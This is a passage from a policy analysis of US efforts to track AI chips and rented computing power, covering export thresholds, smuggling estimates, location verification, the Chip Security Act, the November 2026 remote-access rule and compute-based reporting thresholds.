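The effect of an expiry date depends on what expires. When a pesticide approval such as dicamba's runs out, farmers must stop spraying. When CFATS ran out, the controls ended but the chemicals remained, so one senator could end the programme by preventing a vote to extend it. Inaction can also keep duties from starting. The fertiliser law could not take effect until DHS finished a rule, whereas Congress wrote the medicine-tracing duties into the DSCSA itself, so they take effect on schedule unless the FDA postpones them. A legislature that wants regular reviews of a monitoring programme can require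 a public evaluation every few years without letting the duties expire.

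## Tracking AI chips after sale

Chips are the part of an AI system most like the materials in the older programmes. Unlike a model's weights, which can be copied, an AI chip is a physical object with a serial number, so a stolen chip is missing from its owner's stock. A chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and is of little use alone, because developers train leading models on tens of thousands of them at once. Very few firms design and make these chips, so every one could in principle be registered as it leaves the factory.

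AI chips get harder to follow after they leave the factory. Nvidia alone sells millions of them a year, far more than the number of larger radioactive sources in the United States. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user, and each sale is another opportunity for smuggling, according to the CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise, cited in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). American companies design most of the chips sold abroad but have them made in other countries, so US officers have few chances to intercept them. No general US rule yet requires anyone to know where an exported AI chip is a year after the sale.

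### Total processing performance

Total processing performance (TPP) is the main measure used in export rules to determine which chips to control. It is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. It performs twice as many 8-bit operations, which gives the same TPP, so a maker can't lower a chip's TPP by quoting a different precision.

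| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Place in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | Designed to fall below the 2023 limits |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | Just above the 2022 limit of 4,800 |
| Nvidia H200 | 990 | About 15,800 | BIS considers sales to China case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | About 20,900 | Same, just below the 2026 limit of 21,000 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | About 2,250 | About 36,000 | BIS presumes it will refuse sales to China |

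The first controls, in October 2022, covered chips that exceeded both 4,800 TPP and a limit on the speed of their data links to other chips. Nvidia then altered its chips for China to have slower links but almost the same computing speed. In October 2023, BIS dropped the link limit and added a test for performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. The density test stops chipmakers from avoiding the TPP limit by splitting a large chip into several small ones. Clusters of ordinary computers created a similar gap in the supercomputer controls.

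TPP is still only a proxy. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H200's TPP, but its memory is faster than that of the H100, the H200's predecessor. Memory speed matters a great deal when a company runs a finished model for customers. BIS's latest limit for sales to China therefore covers memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

### Tiers, caps and five named countries

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world.

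| Tier | Countries | Limit on chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 close allies, such as Japan and the United Kingdom | Almost none |
| 2 | Most others, including India, Poland and Singapore | 790 million TPP per country until the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H200s |
| 3 | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia | Presumption of refusal |

In the middle tier, a company could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H200s) without a licence, and these purchases didn't count towards the national cap. American cloud companies that passed a security review could exceed the cap, but could put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country.

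A cap limits diversion in a way that monitoring does not, because smugglers cannot divert more chips from Malaysia than Malaysia receives. But it also restricts legitimate buyers in capped countries such as Poland. Industry and several allies protested, and in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster describes a long period in which exporters could not tell which parts still applied. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule, including its control on model weights, on 19 November 2026.

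The same document introduced a much narrower requirement, under which exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The requirement doesn't apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. An exporter can therefore supply an American company's data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but needs one to supply a Malaysian competitor.

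The location of a company's headquarters is a crude proxy for its trustworthiness, but it is easier to check than the company's intentions. Choosing countries by diversion risk also keeps Poland off the list. However, a smuggler can set up in a country other than the five listed. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and BIS says it may impose import restrictions or tighter export rules on countries whose governments tolerate evasion. These measures may be enough if BIS notices the new route quickly, which depends on knowing where the chips are.

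### Conditions for selling the H200 to China

China can now buy some chips it could not buy in 2024. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

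The exporter must meet several conditions. Americans must already be able to buy the chip, and sales to China must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need. The total sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers, so if it has delivered a million H200s at home, it can send up to 500,000. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no faster than stated in the application.

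The exporter must also certify that the chips are not for military use, describe how the buyer will screen its own customers, and list any remote users from China, Russia and six other countries. If the buyer rents out the chips, it needs BIS approval to transfer model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the application.

A laboratory can check the limits on speed, and Nvidia's sales records can show whether it has kept to the 50 percent cap, but there is no comparable test for a promise about military use. BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. In practice, it would rely on Chinese data centres to report on their own customers, in a country where its inspectors have had particular difficulty. The conditions therefore protect American supply better than they control how the chips are used in China.

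China's government has turned out to be the tighter constraint. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, although several big internet companies had each obtained around 10,000. The stockpile exceeds one prominent estimate of all the AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. If Beijing allows these chips in, smuggling will matter mainly for Blackwell and later chips, which Chinese companies still can't buy legally.

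### How many chips reach China illegally

The estimate is that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled over those two years, which Tavenner equates to one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI has also modelled the total.

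These models start from cases that prosecutors or journalists have uncovered. Feldgoise counts more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum. The researchers then have to estimate how much smuggling nobody has discovered. If half is hidden, the true total is twice the known amount, and if 90 percent is hidden, it is ten times the known amount. The same evidence can therefore produce totals that differ by a factor of five, and the CNAS range is wider still. Smuggling is not negligible, however, since even the known cases involve very large sums.

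*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the research group C4ADS, instead uses Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and company registers. These point to purchases by universities, shipments through South-East Asia, and a $4.6 billion importer already under American scrutiny. Such records may reveal routes that no prosecutor has found, but they usually show what a buyer ordered or a company imported, not where the chips were installed.

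Prosecutors have brought larger cases over time. In October 2025 a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty over exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The Justice Department announced the case in December, on the same day that Trump said he would allow sales of the H200. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, alleging that they sent restricted chips to China through a South-East Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion of servers. Investigators have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers, according to *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025). These devices help investigators build a case only when they already suspect a shipment.

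The most prominent inquiry concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies and says some of the chips may have gone to China. US officials have accused a former Megaspeed executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

In 2025 Jensen Huang said "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

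In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the senators that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them, and that he had not thought Megaspeed was doing so. Export law sets a stricter test, under which awareness of a high probability of diversion counts as knowledge. The public evidence doesn't yet settle whether Nvidia met that test, which depends on what its staff saw and which questions they asked. Routine checks on where chips are would leave much less room for this dispute.

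### Timing a signal

Satellite positioning signals don't reach well inside data centres and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concluded that methods based on signal delay were more promising for locating chips.

In a location check, a trusted server called a landmark, whose location is known, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The landmark confirms that the signature belongs to that chip and measures how long the reply took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare an answer in advance.

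Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go out and back, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × (round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2)

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. The real distance is usually much less, since cables bend and equipment takes time to respond. If the landmark is in Singapore, a chip that answers in 10 milliseconds can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds by cable. Radio waves travel through air at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a smuggler could save time with a radio link, but the round trip would still take more than 17 milliseconds.

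The reply time gives only an upper bound on the chip's distance from the landmark. A smuggler can add a delay to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal arrive sooner than physics allows, so a fast reply proves that the chip is nearby. Someone has to investigate slow replies, which may come from a diverted chip or just a congested network. They also have to investigate chips that never reply because their owner has switched them off or keeps them offline.

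The landmark also has to be close enough. A 1,000-kilometre circle around Hanoi includes much of southern China, so a chip in northern Vietnam would need to respond to a nearby landmark within a millisecond or two to prove that it hadn't crossed the border. Using several landmarks helps, because the chip must lie where their circles overlap. According to IAPS estimates reported by Transformer, the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Existing cloud servers could probably do some of the work.

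The secret key is the weakest point. If someone with physical access to a chip extracts its key, a computer in Malaysia could use it to answer for a chip in China, and the response times would be consistent with Malaysia. Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that each chip be identified by small physical differences in its hardware, which are harder to copy than a key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests. Extracting keys one chip at a time would also be slow and expensive for a smuggler with 10,000 chips, so an imperfect check could still deter large shipments.

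### Inspecting a random sample

The older alternative is to send someone to look. Suppose that smugglers have diverted a fraction *d* of all exported chips, and that inspectors choose *n* chips at random from the sales records and try to find each one. The chance that a given chip is in the right place is 1 − d, and the chance that all of them are is (1 − d)^n. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore

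1 − (1 − d)^n

If 1 percent of chips have been diverted, checking 300 at random gives inspectors about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one diverted chip. This chance hardly depends on the total number of chips, as long as the total is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks work about as well for five million chips as for 50,000. If only 0.1 percent have been diverted, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

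Random checks could also reduce disagreement about how much smuggling there is. If inspectors found three chips missing out of 300, the true rate would probably lie between about 0.2 and 3 percent. That estimate would be much more reliable than one based on guesses about how many schemes remain hidden. BIS's current end-use checks can't produce such an estimate because the agency deliberately picks suspicious buyers.

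The formula assumes that inspectors choose chips independently, but smugglers tend to divert whole shipments. If each data centre's chips are either all present or all missing, checking 100 chips in each of three data centres counts as only three checks, with a 3 percent chance of success. Visiting 300 chips at nearly as many sites is far more expensive. The formula also assumes that inspectors can identify the chips they see. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set out dummy servers to deceive auditors, so an inspector would need to switch the machines on and confirm their identities.

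*Tracking AI Chips*, an October 2026 CSET study by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared the available methods: inspections in person, by post or by video; inventory management software; and geolocation by satellite positioning, inference from network connections, or signal timing. It assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

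The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each of the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. This is probably because, by the sampling formula, 300 visits find about three diverted chips at a diversion rate of 1 percent, whereas a timing system can query every connected chip at very little extra cost. Because the result held in every scenario, it is less likely to depend on one doubtful cost estimate, though all the scenarios share the same model.

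CSET still sees serious limitations in signal timing and recommends inspections as a supplement. Timing can identify a data centre whose chips have stopped responding, and an inspector can then find out why. BIS has few export control officers, and choosing sites this way would make better use of them than relying on old shipping records.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a House version. The act would require location verification for the advanced chips on BIS's control list. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

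The original bill allowed 180 days to put the checks in place. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The department could choose among software, firmware, hardware and physical methods, including audits at the approved site. The requirement would apply when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so it would do little about chips already in China.

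In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three chip measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains. The Megaspeed affair then gave them momentum. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach three chip bills. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

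The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that same week. Location checks remain voluntary until both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it.

### Objections and replies

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing and wants the bill to pass, so Nvidia's own actions are better evidence.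 It has already deployed a tool, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia will also require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

Critics of the 180-day deadline pointed out that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* replies that Nvidia's chips already have the necessary hardware, so the company would only have to update their firmware, the built-in software that controls them. Transformer cites estimates that the update would cost under $1 million and take perhaps six months. These figures come from researchers who favour the idea, but even ten times that cost would be small compared with the value of the smuggled chips.

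Security is a harder question. Nvidia opposes kill switches and hidden access, and any new function on a chip gives attackers another possible target. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill forbids kill switches. But the passage it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which disables a chip outside a permitted area, so a company could still add either voluntarily. Signal timing needs neither a kill switch nor a geofence, because the chip only has to sign a number.

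It also reveals little about the owner, because the landmark measures roughly how far away a chip is and receives no information about the data on it or the model it is running. A competitor could still learn something about a company's capacity from a regular record of which chips are online, so the rules should limit who can see that record. Companies that keep their data centres offline could use the audits the bill permits.

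Lost sales may be the most serious cost. Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips in 2025, and buyers elsewhere may also prefer hardware that doesn't send data to an American company. European factories already resist tracking devices in machine tools for similar reasons. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argues that the bill is not yet workable and could do more harm than good. For now, though, buyers that reject Nvidia have few equivalent alternatives, and Huawei was well behind in quality and quantity when Transformer examined the issue. The risk of lost sales will grow as Chinese chips improve.

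Rehman objects instead that the bill requires too little. It describes the audits as "periodic", which doesn't clearly mean random or unannounced, and an operator who knows the date can bring chips back for the visit or hide evidence. Since the Commerce Department may accept audits instead of signal timing, weak audits could satisfy the law while catching almost nobody. Rehman has no legal training and is reading one draft, but the objection follows from the sampling formula, which works only if the operator can't predict the sample. The department could fix this in its own rules by choosing sites at random and giving little notice.

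Location checks also can't catch buyers who obtain chips by deceiving the manufacturer rather than by smuggling them after a legitimate sale. CSIS notes an allegation that Huawei used front companies to have the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make more than two million chips for it. The alleged deception came before manufacture, so only a check on the customer could have stopped it. Location checks don't reveal who is using a chip, either. A customer in Beijing can train a model on a chip in Johor that passes every timing test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access through cloud services a path of least resistance for companies that can't import the hardware.

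## Monitoring rented computing power

A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips can rent them. For example, it can open an account with a data centre in Malaysia, send its data and code over the internet, and download the trained model.

Until November 2026, it was generally legal to rent Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. The law firm Wiley traces this to January 2009, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). BIS repeated that view in 2014. Meanwhile, its controls on the chips themselves became much stricter. By May 2026, according to BIS guidance (2026), an exporter needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever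 the chips were going. An exporter therefore needed a licence to sell a chip to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Johor, but a Malaysian company next door could buy the same chip and rent it to that subsidiary.

ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for diverting chips, supplied Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. Before November, renting out chips could be legal even where smuggling them was a crime.

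### The data-centre control

The BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 controls the chips rather than declaring the rental of computing power an export. Anyone who exports advanced chips or servers, re-exports them, or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know the items will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group of more than 20 that includes China and Russia. BIS will consider applications case by case, without a presumption of refusal.

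Suppose a server maker wants to sell 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a data centre in Japan, which is not one of the five countries for which sellers now need a licence because of diversion risk. The seller has to ask who will use the chips. It needs a licence if the data centre plans to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai, but not if it plans to rent out only 500. The Shanghai company can't avoid the control by renting through a broker or a Japanese subsidiary, because the control covers indirect access and is based on the renter's ultimate parent. "Knowledge" has its usual broad meaning in export law, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects "robust due diligence" on customers, including on who owns or controls them.

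"Significant" has an exact meaning, which is more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the measure of chip speed used in the export rules. An H100's TPP is about 15,800, the same as an H200's, so the threshold is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The limit on the number of chips falls as they get faster.

| Nvidia chip | TPP of each chip | Chips that reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | About 2,400 |
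| H100 or H200 | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | About 330 |

The rule counts "linked data centers" together to keep operators from staying below the limit by putting half the chips in another building. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. But a customer could still rent 700 chips from each of three unrelated providers, much as GAO's investigators bought radioactive material from two vendors in amounts just below a limit. Splitting the order makes training a large model less efficient, because training works best on chips with very fast connections between them. It matters much less for running a finished model, where each chip or small group of chips can handle separate requests.

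BIS's introduction to the rule also refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another, so it is unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all such customers together. Ten Chinese start-ups renting 100 H100s each would put a data centre over the limit only if their rentals are added together. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious operator will probably add them.

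### Changes of use and existing services

An honest sale can lead to a forbidden use later. Suppose the Japanese data centre fills up with Japanese customers, one of them leaves after a year, and the operator offers the space to the company in Shanghai. The owner or operator would then need a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. This requirement clearly improves on a check made only at the time of sale, because a data centre can change its customers quickly. However, BIS gets no automatic notice under the rule when customers change, so it has to find out some other way.

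Foreign companies often rely on an exemption in export law for foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also removes this exemption when companies know the chips will serve the prohibited end use, so building American chips into a foreign server doesn't exempt them.

Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". That wording suggests BIS is relying more on blocking new chip supplies than on punishing past sales, which is a serious threat to any data centre that plans to upgrade. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, so operators who relied on the 2009 opinion may want legal advice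 before they apply.

Data centres may supply any amount of computing power for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS judges that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless trade, but this use restriction is hard to check, because the same chips can run a recommender and train a language model on the same day, and the customer's invoice would look identical for either use.

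### What fits below the threshold

Whether 12 million TPP is the right limit depends on what a customer could do with slightly less. Dividing by 16 converts the limit to 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17. Training runs rarely reach a chip's top speed. At 40 percent of that speed, a cluster just below the limit would perform about 3 × 10^17 useful operations a second, or about 10^25 in a year.

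That is enough to train a serious model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that training the Chinese developer's model took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links to other chips. That would take about five months on 760 such chips. DeepSeek-V3 was among the best open-weight models when it came out, although it is now far behind. A company also needs computing power for experiments before the final training run and for serving customers afterwards. The threshold is therefore likely to hold back a leading Chinese laboratory considerably, but still allow a small team with a clear purpose to train something useful.

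### Reactions, and what BIS could still change

BIS made the change as an interim final rule, which took effect before the public could comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster tells companies to concentrate on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centres. The deadline for existing services comes four weeks after comments close, so BIS would have to make any changes quickly to help those services.

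John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said China had exploited such loopholes "for years". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS staff will still have to interpret the rule and process the licences.

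The costs fall largely on South-East Asia. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of all the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) that investors had become more selective but had not pulled out. Projects that depend on Chinese customers may struggle to find funding. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project thought up to half of the future capacity companies have signed for in the region "may not happen".

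That last estimate comes from one anonymous source, whose explanation makes it less alarming. He said operators had contracted for large amounts of electricity in advance to lock in the price, and had reserved half of that capacity for Chinese clients. Some of this capacity was meant for demand that might never have come. Still, Malaysia will probably lose legitimate business because of the rule, since many Chinese customers of its data centres have no link to the military.

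The region's governments have mostly chosen to cooperate. Singapore said it was studying the details (Garekar 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). Malaysia told its data centres to comply, and Park Ji-eun (2026) reports on the Korean news site iNews24 that the Malaysian government is considering a law to oversee them and their use of advanced chips. Such a law could help BIS more than extra American inspectors would, because Malaysian officials can enter a building in Johor without asking another government.

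On 24 November BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, and Malaysia told data centres not to host or serve them. As with the DEA's opioid data, the authorities acted late even though they already knew whom to look at. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024, and by June 2025 Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed and American agents had visited it with the Singapore police. The criminal investigation may have been one reason to wait. President Trump suggested another, saying that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

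### Customer checks by cloud providers

The new control applies to exported chips, so it does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, since those chips never leave the United States. To cover such rentals, a government has to regulate the service.

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that companies renting out large amounts of AI computing power have duties similar to those of banks, which must establish who their clients are and report suspicious ones. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. The checks would apply only above a threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers, and the government would keep revising it. Egan and Heim's best argument is that controls on rented computing power can be more precise than controls on chip sales. A government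 that permits the sale of a chip can hardly take the chip back, whereas a provider can limit how much a customer rents and cut off access the same day.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to identify foreign customers, find out who really owned them, and keep records such as their addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. Providers would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. They would have had to check every customer to find out which ones were foreign.

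Commerce had not finished the rule when the administration changed in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the executive order behind the rule's duty to report AI training. The customer identification part rested on a different order, which Trump had signed on the last full day of his first term, so a later Commerce Department could have completed that part. As with the fertiliser law, the legal power existed, but no seller had a duty under it.

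The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control foreigners' remote access to controlled items in the same way as exports. It would remove the doubt that the 2009 opinion created and could cover chips in American data centres, but it would not itself require anyone to get a licence. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced the current version in 2025, and the House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The House passed an earlier version in 2024, but the Senate did not. The current version will also lapse unless the Senate passes it before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

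### What a provider can see

A cloud provider knows a good deal about a customer before looking at any of the customer's work. It has a name, a payment method and the network addresses from which people log in. It also knows which chips the customer rents, how many and for how long. From these it can calculate the most computing the customer could have done:

greatest possible operations = chips × top speed × seconds rented

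A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days can't have performed more than about 2.6 × 10^24 operations at 16-bit precision. If a duty begins at 10^26 operations, the provider can rule out this customer using only the bill. To reach 10^26, a customer would need about 28 million chip-hours at full speed, or about 70 million at a realistic 40 percent of full speed. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, 70 million chip-hours would cost $140 million, so very few customers would need a closer look.

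The bill reveals much less about purpose, and can't show whether the customer is training a weather model or one that designs pathogens. The provider can learn a little more by observing the traffic between chips, because chips training one model together exchange data constantly, while chips answering users' questions mostly work independently. This distinction is becoming less reliable because developers now train models partly by having them produce huge numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones, and much of that process looks like ordinary use.

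To learn more, the provider would have to inspect the customer's code and data. Customers have good reasons to object, since a hospital's data is private and an AI developer may be renting from a competitor such as Google or Microsoft. Many customers also encrypt their work. A provider could instead ask the customer to state its purpose and check whether the pattern of use is consistent with it, which would catch customers who lie without disguising their use.

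Front companies and resellers are a bigger weakness. If a broker in Singapore rents 5,000 chips and sublets them, the data centre's operator knows only who the broker is, unless the broker has to disclose its own customers' names. A customer can also divide its work among several providers so that each account looks ordinary. Drug distributors had the same problem until their 2022 settlement required them to pool their data. Cloud providers have no similar clearinghouse for customer data, and competitors would need legal protection to share customer lists, along with strict limits on how they could use them.

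### Reporting thresholds for training runs

Governments can instead require developers to report. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of its safety tests and how they protected its weights. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations at the time, so the general threshold was aimed at the next generation of models.

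The threshold of 10^26 operations was sensible because it was clear. A developer can estimate the operations in advance and choose whether to exceed it, and a cloud provider's records can confirm the estimate. Reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s running at 40 percent of top speed, which is more than forty times the size of a significant cluster under the November rule. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and a draft BIS rule that would have made the reports quarterly did not advance.

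US states have since adopted the same threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also uses the 10^26 threshold.

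These laws may already fail to cover many of the models they were written for. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. If Anthropic counts operations as California does, those models are not frontier models under California law. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it has trained at least one model above the threshold, but duties that apply to each frontier model, such as publishing a report when releasing it, would not cover the rest.

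Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order would need, three years later,

10^26 ÷ 6^3 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23

A cluster of 760 H100s could perform that many in about 18 days. The sixfold figure is an average, and progress may be slower for some abilities, but even a much lower rate would have made the threshold obsolete. The supercomputer controls of the 1990s also became obsolete.

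Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the training compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. A regulator who relied on them would overestimate how many models the threshold covers. Company reports or providers' records would correct the error, but California's law depends on developers to recognise that it covers them.

Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would cover the leading models again, along with many that pose no particular danger, and it would have to be lowered again within a year or two. Egan and Heim's threshold, which the government would keep revising, is better in principle. In California's slow version of this, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

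In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested regulating companies based on how much they spend on AI research instead of the size of each model. A laboratory can train an excellent model with few operations, but it usually does so only after years of expensive experiments. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If so, the total that a company rents or owns remains worth monitoring, even though the size of one training run is now a poor guide to the result. But a spending test misses a small company that copies a leader's methods, or trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, at a fraction of the cost.

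## Restricting who can reach an AI model

A company's chips and training runs are poor predictors of what its model can do, so governments have also tried to restrict access to the model itself. People can use a model by running a copy of its weights or by sending requests to a company that runs one. The Commerce Department has tried to control both through export law, and AI companies have built their own restrictions into the services they sell.

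### The export category for model weights

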